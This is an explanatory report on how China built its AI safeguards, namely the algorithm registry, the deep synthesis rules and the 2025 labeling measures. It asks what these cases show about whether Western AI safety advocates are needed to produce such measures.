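# AI safeguards in China and other countries with few Western safety advocates, and what they show about who is needed to produce such measures

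## What a comparison between countries can show about who produced a safeguard

An AI safeguard is a rule, test, label, disclosure or company practice meant to reduce any kind of harm from AI systems, whoever imposes it. Examples include a law that requires developers to report serious incidents and a visible label on a synthetic video. Governments, standards bodies and companies all produce safeguards, and Western safety advocates sometimes do too. These advocates are researchers and organisations, mostly American and British, that campaign or advise governments on catastrophic risks from AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. Several countries adopted safeguards even though these advocates had little or no presence there.

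China is the main example. In November 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and two ministries signed a binding regulation on "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Its requirements, which took effect in January 2023, included a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might mislead the public. Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls China the first country to curb deepfakes. At the time, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, a law meant to cover AI across all its uses, and the United States had no comparable general rule. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Chinese policy analysts had hoped to follow the European debate and learn from it, but the slow progress of the AI Act forced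 them to go ahead without a foreign model.

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reconstructs the history of the Chinese rules. The people involved were party and government officials, Chinese academics, journalists, technology companies and internet users alarmed by face-swapping videos. American ideas appear at several points in this history, but Western groups that campaign on catastrophic risk do not. The conclusion that such groups are dispensable, in China and everywhere else, is only partly right, and the part that is wrong matters more to anyone deciding whether to fund or join one.

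### The inference, cell by cell

An actor is necessary to a safeguard if the safeguard would not have appeared without that actor. The claim that safety advocates are necessary can be general, meaning that no country gets a certain kind of safeguard without them, or local, meaning that a particular law in one country would have failed without them. A comparison between countries can refute the general claim, but it provides much less evidence about the local one.

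For any actor and any kind of safeguard, a country falls into one of four cells:

| | Safeguard appears | Safeguard does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor present** | The actor may have caused it, or it may have come anyway | The actor's presence is not enough to bring it about |
| **Actor absent** | The actor is not necessary for safeguards of this kind everywhere | The actor may be necessary, or something else may be missing |

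In 2018, China had neither Western safety advocates pressing for labels on AI-generated media nor a rule requiring them. That is consistent with the idea that label rules need such advocates, but also with many other explanations, such as that China had not yet had its first face-swapping scandal. By 2023, China had a label rule, still without the advocates. This one case disproves the general claim that label rules need Western safety advocates, no matter how many countries have both.

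Now imagine a Western country in the top left cell, where advocates campaigned for a label law and the legislature passed one. Does the Chinese case show that the campaign made no difference? Seawright, in *Beyond Mill*, gives the reason why it does not, using a standard notation for cause and effect. Write Y = 1 if a country gets the law and Y = 0 if it does not. The effect of the advocates in the Western country is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them:

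Y₁(with) − Y₁(without)

The first term is 1 because the law passed. Nobody can observe the second, Y₁(without), because the advocates were there. The comparison substitutes China's result, Y₂(without), which is also 1. The estimated effect is then 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that the advocates made no difference. But the substitution is valid only if Y₁(without) = Y₂(without), meaning that the Western country would have done what China did if it had had no advocates. China had a powerful regulator whose central mission was online content. A country without such a regulator might have done nothing, in which case Y₁(without) is 0 and the true effect is 1.

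Seawright considers this a stricter assumption than any widely used statistical technique requires, and tests it on two conservative American billionaires who differ in how openly they pursue their politics. The two men share a country, a class and many opinions, but they differ in family background, friends and home town, any of which might explain the contrast. Even imaginary twin billionaires living in the same building would have slightly different acquaintances and information. Countries differ much more than that. Seawright still sees some uses for comparison, including suggesting the conditions under which a cause matters more or less. The label example suggests that advocates may matter less where a strong content regulator already exists.

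John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, described two methods that are still used to compare countries. The method of agreement takes cases that share an outcome and looks for the one circumstance they have in common. For labels, that would mean collecting very different countries that all require them and asking what else they share. The method of difference takes two cases with different outcomes that match in every circumstance except one, and treats that circumstance as the cause or an indispensable part of it. Social scientists adopted both methods, although Kurzman (2025), in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*, points out that Mill explicitly rejected them for the study of society.

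Mill argued that the method of difference cannot be applied to countries because no suitable pair can exist. Laws are themselves effects of earlier causes, so two nations alike in everything except one law would have that law in common too. The method of agreement fails because of what Mill, in *A System of Logic*, calls the plurality of causes: the same effect can arise from different causes in different places. If an effect turns up in a country that lacks the supposed cause, Mill allows the conclusion that "the effect is sometimes produced without it", but not that the cause contributes nothing where it is present. He criticized people who asked how something could have helped one country prosper when another had prospered without it.

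With only a few cases, the methods also need strong assumptions. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four: causes that work without exception, no errors of measurement, a single cause, and no interaction between causes. All four are doubtful for AI safeguards. Advocates might raise the odds of a law without guaranteeing it. Their presence is a matter of degree, since a foreign institute with no office in Beijing may still have readers there. Several actors usually push for a safeguard at once, and the effect of one can depend on how strong the others are.

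The Chinese case is still useful. Mill thought we learn more from a single instance where a suspected cause is absent than from a great many that repeat the pattern. By that standard, one labeling rule from a country without Western safety advocates is better evidence than another from a country that has them.

### Four ways the inference fails

Even the modest conclusion that an actor is not necessary everywhere can mislead if the country is put in the wrong category or the category is misread.

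A country with few safety advocates may have a safeguard because a substitute, meaning a different actor, did the work that an advocate, lab or regulator does elsewhere. Much of an advocate's work is noticing a danger, publicizing it and giving officials a workable proposal. In China, state newspapers can publicize the danger, and officials recruit academics to help with the proposal. If someone has to do this work in every country, then the work is necessary even though no particular group is. So a country that lost its advocates would still lose the safeguard unless someone else took over their work.

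An idea may also cross a border without the people who first argued for it. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited research from the United States. The sources included a project on detecting fake videos at DARPA, the American military's research agency, and an explainer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. These were not campaigns about catastrophic risk, so the episode does not show that Western safety advocates influenced China's labels. But it shows that advocates' ideas could reach a country where the advocates themselves are absent.

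Comparisons can also mislead when similar texts serve different aims. New York City publishes a directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and an expert mentioned it to the CAC during consultations on the regulation that created China's algorithm registry. Sheehan notes that the public entries in the two systems resemble each other. But the city's directory covers public agencies and helps citizens oversee their government, while the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives the public. Because these are different safeguards, the Chinese registry does not show that a country can get New York's kind of transparency without transparency campaigners.

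A rule can also go unenforced. Zhang argues that China's 2023 measures on generative AI offer the public "little protective value" and serve mainly to signal to industry that the state wants growth. The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies some of them with data and buys their products, so on this view it has little reason to regulate them strictly. But in the same article, Zhang says the major driver of the government's activity on AI is fear of losing control over public discussion. The government may therefore enforce the censorship provisions in a set of rules more strictly than the consumer protection provisions, so a researcher has to check enforcement provision by provision.

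### How China makes AI rules

Looking for substitutes in China requires knowing who takes part in making the rules. Sheehan finds little sign that Xi Jinping, the country's leader, directed AI regulation up to 2023. State media had not described him as doing so, and the texts lacked the hard-line approach to trade-offs that marks his interventions elsewhere. Xi sets a direction, as in a 2018 speech that called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and leaves others to work out what it means.

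Most of that work has fallen to the CAC, which was created in 2014 and belongs to both the Communist Party and the government. The agency knows less about the law and engineering of AI than about controlling online content, so it consults outside experts. Sheehan reports that a single regulation may involve more than a hundred of them, from universities, think tanks and companies. Some offer general comments, while others draft passages, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University are among the academics prominent in these debates. The choice of experts depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus leads the drafting, since the head of a bureau may have an existing network and may prefer lawyers to engineers or the reverse.

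Once a bureau has a text, it goes through several rounds of comment:

1. The CAC's other bureaus read the draft.
2. Other ministries and agencies with an interest in the subject respond.
3. The CAC publishes the draft, and companies, experts and ordinary citizens send in comments.
4. The ministries see a revised version, and the CAC issues the final text, often jointly with some of them.

The regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see in a feed, took about four months from public draft to signature in 2021, and the one on deep synthesis took ten. Only the CAC's name appeared on both drafts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also signed the final versions, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, the competition authority, signed the one on recommendation algorithms.

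These signatures give the CAC allies within the bureaucracy and more capacity for enforcement, but the CAC may have to make concessions to get them. The final regulation on recommendation algorithms contained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices that the draft had lacked, and Sheehan thinks the competition authority most likely asked for it. A provision can therefore get into a Chinese AI rule because a ministry wanted it in return for its support, without any campaigner being involved.

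Technical knowledge comes from bodies that are close to the state but are not regulators. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, in practice leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies, universities and government bodies that several ministries set up in 2017. In early 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to form a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with the large platforms, drafted a pledge of industry "self-discipline" and wrote technical requirements for news recommendation systems, which had become an official certification by 2020. This work took place well before the CAC published its full regulations and gave companies an early view of the likely direction of the rules. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the committee, later headed the alliance's Safety and Security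 Governance Committee, founded in September 2023.

After the CAC issues a regulation, the Chinese standards committee TC260 works out much of the detail by turning the rules into technical requirements. For instance, the deep synthesis regulation required watermarks on generated content, and a standard published in 2023 clarified what that involved.

The CAC also has to win support from above. In December 2020, the Communist Party's Central Committee issued a long list of legal problems to address by 2025, which included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the obvious regulator for both.

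Sheehan sums up the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is real-world roots, such as a new technology, business model or scandal that creates a need for policy. The second is Xi's priorities and party ideology, which determine whether officials see a problem and how they describe it. The third is the "world of ideas", where academics, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. The fourth is the party and state bureaucracies, which write the text. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and most of the activity on AI up to 2023 took place in the last two.

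A Western advocacy group would belong in the third layer. China's third layer was already active, though nobody there seriously proposes what Xi has ruled out. The debate over AI was unusually open by Chinese standards, perhaps because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had spent decades defending a position on them.

### Tracing a rule backwards

The evidence for this picture comes from Sheehan, who works backward from the final text of a regulation. He breaks it into terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one through earlier drafts, state newspapers, academic work and company reports. Unusual terms are easier to trace. "Deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before May 2020, when the research institute of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, published a report recommending it as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". In January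 2022 the CAC published a draft regulation with the new term in its title. Sheehan also spoke to advisers who had worked on the drafting and could say which public outcry had led to a particular provision.

Political scientists call this kind of work process tracing. It follows one rule through one country, so it doesn't have to assume that China and some Western state would have behaved alike without advocates, the assumption that undermines the two-country comparison. Seawright cites critics of cross-country comparison who prefer within-case methods for much the same reason. A record of when a provision first appeared, backed by testimony from someone who helped draft the rule, is good evidence about who shaped it.

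The record still has gaps, and most drafting happens in private. Even with Tencent, where the paper trail is unusually clear, Sheehan cannot tell whether the company lobbied for its term or officials picked it up from general use. Sheehan also warns that the lines joining events in the funnel diagram do not necessarily represent causes. Some of the scholars who advise the CAC publicize their role, and they have an interest in making it sound large. A private conversation with a foreign researcher would not appear in a newspaper archive, so the absence of Western advocates from the record is weaker evidence than the presence of Chinese academics.

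Tracing also needs an existing rule to start from. It can identify the people who shaped China's label rule, but it can't reveal which safeguards China lacks because no one there pressed for them.

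## China's algorithm registry

China's regulation on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute over a news app and has the longer history of the two regulations whose origins Sheehan traced. It took effect in March 2022 and created the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies must describe the algorithms that choose, rank or generate content for the Chinese public.

### Toutiao and the missing editor-in-chief

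ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, launched Toutiao ("Headlines") in 2012. An algorithm picked the stories for each user, and by 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China. In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app was a neutral platform whose only purpose was to match people with content that interested them, vulgar or not. He didn't think it should teach users values, and he rejected the suggestion that it needed an editor-in-chief.

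Earlier in 2016, Xi had demanded that official media serve the party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, ran an editorial that contradicted Toutiao's founder point by point without naming the company. It argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The first article blamed them for spreading vulgar content, and the second for trapping readers in an "information cocoon". The third accused Toutiao of copyright violations and called on the government to improve its regulations.

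In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app closed its social news channel and made a channel of party-friendly news the default. In January 2018 ByteDance tried to calm things down by having a senior engineer explain the algorithm at a public event. In April the CAC and the broadcasting regulator each summoned the company again. The CAC then ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. The founder apologized and promised to bring his algorithms into line with national values.

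Some complaints were about ordinary harm to consumers. State television had accused Toutiao of showing users dubious medical advertisements, and an employee of another news app told Sheehan that the team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever user numbers fell. But Sheehan thinks the core motive was control over the news. Since 1949 the party had largely decided which stories the media featured prominently. Private media and websites weakened that power, but the party could still hold a person responsible for each choice. Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories based on the reader's interests.

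The *People's Daily* thus did much of what a campaign group would do. It is less clear which actor was necessary. Two regulators punished ByteDance separately within the same month, so another agency might well have taken up the issue if the CAC had not. The interview probably affected the timing more than the outcome, since an app that bypassed the party's choice of news would eventually have come into conflict with the party.

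The CAC first attempted rules in December 2019, when it told platforms, in a broad regulation on online content, to use their algorithms to promote "positive" information. The pandemic slowed the work until the Central Committee's list of December 2020 revived it. The CAC published draft provisions in August 2021 and signed the final text on 31 December.

The provisions, which never use the term "artificial intelligence", require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to be able to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. They give users the right to switch off recommendations, to delete the tags platforms use to profile them, and to get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination or to get people addicted, and one article protects workers scheduled by algorithms.

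### What a company files and what the public sees

Providers must file if their algorithms have "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", phrases the provisions do not define. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that, in practice, filing is mandatory for all AI services open to the public in China, including those developed abroad.

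On paper, the filing comes after the launch. A provider has ten working days from the start of the service to submit it, ten more to report any later change, and twenty to cancel the entry after closing the service. The submission has three parts:

1. The first identifies the company and the employee responsible for the algorithm, with proof of employment and a signed letter of commitment.
2. The second describes the algorithm, including its training data, and contains a report in which the company assesses the algorithm's security.
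3. The third connects the algorithm to a product. The company states where in the app users encounter the algorithm, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors.

Much of the early knowledge about the second part comes from *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), which draws on screenshots in the CAC's manual for companies. On the form, companies reported the name and source of every data set used in training, and whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du concluded that filing did not give the government direct access to the algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had thought.

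The CAC provides different self-assessment report templates for seven types of algorithm, from personalized recommendation to delivery scheduling. Every template covers risk mitigation and the protection of users' rights. The recommendation template also covers how the company keeps content diverse, while the generative AI templates cover the security of the model and its data. Each company writes its own report, which is not made public.

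The public entries contain little detail. Most of the first thirty, which the CAC released in August 2022, were a single page of short answers. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the algorithm adds up measures of how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the sum by a coefficient for interaction. Sheehan and Du point out that someone could have guessed this without knowing anything about this particular algorithm.

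For years, researchers who wanted to search the entries had to download them in batches as Word documents and compile them by hand. On 9 November 2026, the CAC replaced the registry's website with a single filing system for generative AI, other algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. The public can now look up filings online, according to the CAC's launch notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The notice announces no change in how much information an entry contains.

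### How a record became close to a licence

Article 17 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI required providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under existing provisions. Filing, or beian, is traditionally a way of keeping records, but officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Sheehan concluded that they were treating the registry more like a licensing regime. Angela Huyue Zhang, who doubts that China regulates its AI companies strictly, came to nearly the opposite view. She cited lawyers who had observed that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without obtaining a licence before launch.

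*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, resolved much of this disagreement. It drew on interviews, held between April and June 2024, with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the procedure. The interviews revealed two parallel tracks. The original track, for algorithmic services, was still largely a formality, but regulators had added a second one for large models offered to the public. In this second track, the company gives the provincial regulator test accounts, officials or their contractors try out the model before release, and the company may have to adjust it several times before they accept it. Zhang's description fits the first track, and Sheehan's fits the second.

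| | Algorithmic services | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Recommendation, search, filtering, ranking, scheduling and generative AI services | Large generative models offered to the public |
| **Procedure** | Standardized and fully online | Online filing plus direct dealings with the local CAC office |
| **Additional documents** | None | Service agreement, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords, set of test questions |
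| **Review** | Procedural check | Repeated testing and consultation |
| **Published total** | 5,822 entries (November 2025) | 1,245 services (October 2026) |

A company with a new chatbot typically files it on the first track and then goes through the second. Foreign companies must do the same. In July 2026, the Beijing internet regulator announced that seven AI services for phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed their filings (*关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). An app that only uses a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler registration with the local regulator.

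The second track began before it had a clear legal basis. One lawyer quoted by Bit Wise said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." A national standard has since set out security requirements for generative AI, but Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for the offline meetings and testing.

The first track has also become harder to treat as a formality because some app stores require a filing number before they list a new app. A company that depends on those stores has to file before launch, even if the ten-day rule would let it file later. Pi and colleagues therefore classify the whole system as approval before market entry. A company that fails to file may be unable to launch or face a forced takedown or a fine. In extreme cases, the person responsible risks criminal liability.

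### Thousands of entries in China, about eighty in Britain

To find out what such registers do in different countries, Pi and colleagues compared China's registry with the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of algorithms used by government bodies. They used official documents to compare the two systems' aims, legal basis, scope, required information, and disclosure, and also analyzed the published entries.

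By November 2025 the Chinese registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organizations. The registry grew out of a dispute over news feeds, but most of its entries were now for generative AI. Generative AI services for end users made up 67.3 percent of the entries, and another 20 percent were for companies that supply generative AI to other businesses. About three quarters of the organizations had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in the registry seven months before its language model became famous in January 2025.

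These figures cover the track for algorithmic services. The track for large models is smaller but growing quickly. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest two-monthly notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. That is 497 new filings in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The number of registered apps that use someone else's model more than doubled in the same ten months, from 435 to 955. The totals for the two tracks shouldn't be added together, since many chatbots appear in both.

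The British register had roughly eighty records by 2025. It began as a voluntary register in 2021, had fewer than ten records in 2022, and grew after the government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The difference in size is a poor guide to which country is stricter, because the Chinese registry covers private companies across a huge market and the British one covers public bodies.

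A British record contains much more than a Chinese public entry. It describes the model, the data, the role of human reviewers and the risks, and anyone can search the collection. But nobody checks the records, and a department that fails to publish one faces no penalty. In 2022 two English police forces published a record for a tool that grades the risk of future domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not published the assessment. Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold.

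Chinese officials can stop a company from launching a system, whereas in Britain outsiders can read about a system that no regulator has reviewed. The Chinese case is therefore evidence that a country can set up government checks on companies' launches without Western safety advocates.

### Where the idea of a registry came from

The Toutiao dispute explains why China regulated recommendation algorithms, but not why the regulation included a registry. Sheehan describes three possible sources.

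One possible source of the registry is administrative habit. Chinese authorities keep registers of construction projects, published books and even the color of each car. They began registering websites early on, and in 2019 the CAC set up a register of blockchain services. Habit did not guarantee a registry for algorithms, because new registers usually need a regulation requiring them. Mobile apps, for example, had no formal register until August 2023. But if habit was the main source, the CAC needed nobody outside the government to propose the idea. Where officials have no such habit, someone may still have to persuade them to create a registry.

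The second possible source is Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar who made the earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's leading search engine. At a forum on the scandal, Liu argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could know whether Baidu had manipulated its search results for money. By 2019 he was calling for companies to disclose their algorithms publicly so that society could oversee them. If the CAC got the idea from Liu, the registry did have an advocate, a Chinese academic concerned with consumer harm who did the work that campaigners do in other countries. However, Sheehan reports no direct link between Liu's proposal and the drafting, and most of the registry's contents are hidden from the public, which Liu wanted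 to inform.

New York City's directory of agency algorithms has a better documented link to the drafting, through the expert who mentioned it to the CAC. The directory came out of a mayoral order and includes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their students' progress with a prediction. It can't be the original source of the idea, because Liu made his proposal years before the city created it, but it may have influenced the registry's form. Unlike earlier Chinese registers, the algorithm registry publishes descriptions of how the registered algorithms work, much as New York's directory does. If the CAC borrowed that feature, an American transparency measure improved a Chinese safeguard without the American measure's makers being involved. However, the feature could also have come from Liu's demand for disclosure.

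The habit of filing seems the strongest of the three explanations. The CAC already ran a similar register, the party's leadership had told it to deal with recommendation algorithms, and it knew little about how they worked. Liu and New York may account for the part the public can see. Neither was campaigning about catastrophic risk, so none of the three explanations involves Western safety advocates.

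### What officials can do with the filings

The registry is useful to the CAC only if its officials understand the information it collects. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that at one meeting, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors and simplified language. It is also unclear whether anyone could learn enough from a filing, since even the developers of a complex model can't easily explain its individual decisions.

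Sheehan and Du nevertheless thought the registry was a sensible start. Officials had previously lacked even a basic inventory of the country's important algorithms, and so did not know what to ask. Sheehan and Du compared the effort with China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders often called futile until the government had learned enough to tighten control. Sheehan later called the registry "regulatory scaffolding", a structure that officials can reuse for each new rule. Officials have largely used it that way. The CAC extended the registry from recommendation algorithms to deep synthesis and then to generative AI, and in 2025 it added rules on content labels to the filing procedure.

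One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce costs for companies. By February 2026 the city of Beijing had cut its average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The wait may have shortened because companies were better prepared or because officials reviewed filings less closely.

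Local governments also have reasons to want more filings. Shenzhen has offered companies up to one million yuan for each algorithm they register. The registry's growth may therefore reflect industrial policy as much as oversight.

It is hard to tell how often the reviews change a product, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and a company whose model falls short can adjust it and try again. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 large models had completed the process. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, some of which may never have planned a public release. Many products break the rules despite the registry. In July 2026 the CAC said it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊*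 (2026). It is unclear how many had skipped the filing.

Even thin entries can be informative when taken together. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combines all the published records in one spreadsheet to study where companies build generative AI, how fast the industry is growing and the state's role in it. This helps analysts and investors more than it helps users who suspect an algorithm has treated them unfairly. Sheehan and Du contrast the registry with model cards, short public documents proposed by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, which often compare how well a model works for different demographic groups. The Chinese system leaves such judgments to the government.

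The large-model track gives officials the most power, because they can test a model before the public can use it and delay its release. Every insider who spoke to Bit Wise expected officials to use this access mainly to check for forbidden content. The same access could one day help the government control the risks of more advanced AI, but only if officials test for those risks too.

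## Labels on AI-generated content

China's registry collects information about AI services for officials. The country's label rules are meant to inform the people who see those services' output, for example by telling viewers that AI produced a video. The European Union, California, South Korea, India and Vietnam have also passed label laws, and a group of media and software companies developed a technical standard on its own initiative.

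### From a face-swap video to a national rule

In February 2019 a Chinese internet user called "Face Change Bro" replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another actress, Yang Mi, in a clip from the 1994 television drama *Legend of the Condor Heroes*. The clip went viral. People argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of the technique, and within two days the user had removed the video and apologized. According to Sheehan, this episode brought deepfakes into mainstream debate in China, much as face-swapped pornography on Reddit had done in the United States in late 2017.

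A subcommittee of China's legislature was already revising the civil code's section on "likeness rights", which give people some control over the use of their image. In April 2019, two months after the video, the subcommittee announced a ban on using information technology to fabricate someone's likeness. It said "some ministries" had asked it to address face-swapping. The ban protected people whose likeness might be faked, but not viewers who might mistake a fake for real footage.

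The first rules protecting viewers followed a second scandal, over a face-swapping app called Zao. In August 2019 it became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Users and newspapers complained about privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating it. That November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video. The rules banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news and required a conspicuous label on "false audiovisual information" made with it. Sheehan thinks they were probably a hasty response to Zao. The rules did not make clear which apps they covered or what an adequate label would look like.

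Zao probably affected the timing of regulation more than the outcome. The industry committee on online content, which the CAC had requested in early 2019, made deepfakes one of its three subjects. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies for examples of software that created or detected deepfakes. The CAC was clearly moving towards a fuller rule, and face-swapping tools were becoming so easy to use that some other app would have caused the same trouble.

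The fuller rule, the deep synthesis regulation of 2022, required watermarks and labels. It also required companies to review users' prompts and the resulting output, to remind users to get consent from anyone whose face or other biometric features they edit, and to conduct security assessments of tools whose output might involve national security or "the nation's image". China's label requirement was thus part of a package for controlling content, so a country that wanted only the labels would need another reason to require them.

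### How Tencent's term may have widened the rule

Tencent had good reason to worry about a rule on deepfakes, because it owns streaming services, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, all of which could use synthetic images and voices. In the report that proposed the term "deep synthesis", the research institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to describe all AI-generated media as deepfakes. The institute described uses of the technology in entertainment, education and health care, acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference, reviewed American and European bills, and advised governments not to rush.

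The Central Committee still used the word "deepfakes" when it put the subject on its list in December 2020. Thirteen months later, the CAC's draft used Tencent's term and defined it broadly enough to include text and virtual scenes. Sheehan suspects that the report partly backfired, because Tencent got a milder word but also a rule that covered image enhancement and AI-written text, which few people would call deepfakes. He acknowledges that regulators may have planned a broad rule all along.

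OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partner ministries had signed the regulation. The regulation's broad definition covered chatbots, which a rule confined to face-swapping would have missed. If Tencent's report did widen the definition, then China had a label rule ready for AI-written text, which nobody was campaigning for, partly because a company had tried to soften a rule about something else.

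### What came from American research

A rule is borrowed only if a foreign idea reached the country and changed the rule. There is plenty of evidence that Western ideas about deepfakes reached China. Besides the military research project and the think-tank video already mentioned, Chinese articles cited technical work from New York University and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed News had made with the director Jordan Peele. The Chinese word for deepfake, *shendu weizao*, is also a close translation of the English.

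The effect of the American material on the rule is much harder to establish. Chinese journalists got a name for the problem and examples of the harm from that material. But the pressure for legal action that Sheehan documents came from Chinese ministries and internet users, and the scandals that prompted it involved Chinese celebrities and a Chinese app.

China could have borrowed the idea of labeling deepfakes from the United States. In June 2019 Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, introduced a bill that would have required watermarks and written disclosures on them. The CAC's audiovisual rules came five months later, and Tencent's institute subsequently surveyed American proposals of this kind. But a notice is the obvious remedy for a video that people might mistake for a real one, and an agency that supervises online content could have thought of it unaided.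 Congress never passed Clarke's bill, and China adopted a national rule first, even though the United States already had the research, the vocabulary and a draft law.

If China borrowed anything, it was from the American debate about disinformation, which had its own experts and did not depend on Western safety advocates.

### One video, from prompt to feed

The deep synthesis regulation did not specify how large a label should be or who should check for it. The CAC published draft labelling measures in September 2024. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the CAC released the final version on 14 March 2025 jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The measures and a mandatory technical standard both took effect on 1 September 2025. Inside Privacy describes them as implementing existing duties in the rules on recommendation algorithms,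 deep synthesis and generative AI.

The CAC was already filling in the details of its own earlier rules and needed no outcry to prompt the labelling rule. No single scandal explains the rule's timing. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* mentions an AI-generated rumour about a male celebrity gambling in Macau, but the rumour spread in March 2025, six months after the draft.

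Suppose someone asks a Chinese video generator for a vertical clip, 1,080 pixels wide, of a flood that never happened. Two texts set the labeling duties for that clip. The measures appear in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), and the standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025).

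1. **Visible label.** The service puts a notice at the edge or in a corner of the opening frames. The notice must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesized". The characters must be at least 5 percent as tall as the frame's shortest side, which here means 54 pixels, and must stay on screen for at least two seconds.
2. **Metadata label.** The service also writes a field named "AIGC" into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in a file that viewers don't normally see. The field holds a code showing that the clip is AI-generated, the name or code of the service, and a unique number for the clip.
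3. **Download.** The downloaded file must carry the visible label too, unless the user asks for a copy without one. The service may supply such a copy if its user agreement spells out the user's own duty to label, and it must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This exception doesn't extend to the metadata.
4. **Upload.** On posting the clip, the user must declare that AI made it and apply the platform's label. The platform has to check the metadata for itself and place its own notice around the clip.
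5. **Second entry.** The platform adds its own name and a new reference number to the metadata, so the file now records both where it came from and where it was posted.

Metadata often goes missing, so the measures also tell platforms what to do with weaker evidence:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the clip as AI-generated | The clip is AI-generated | 1 |
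| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The clip may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The clip is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

Text can carry a notice at the beginning, middle or end, while audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". App stores must ask developers whether their app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

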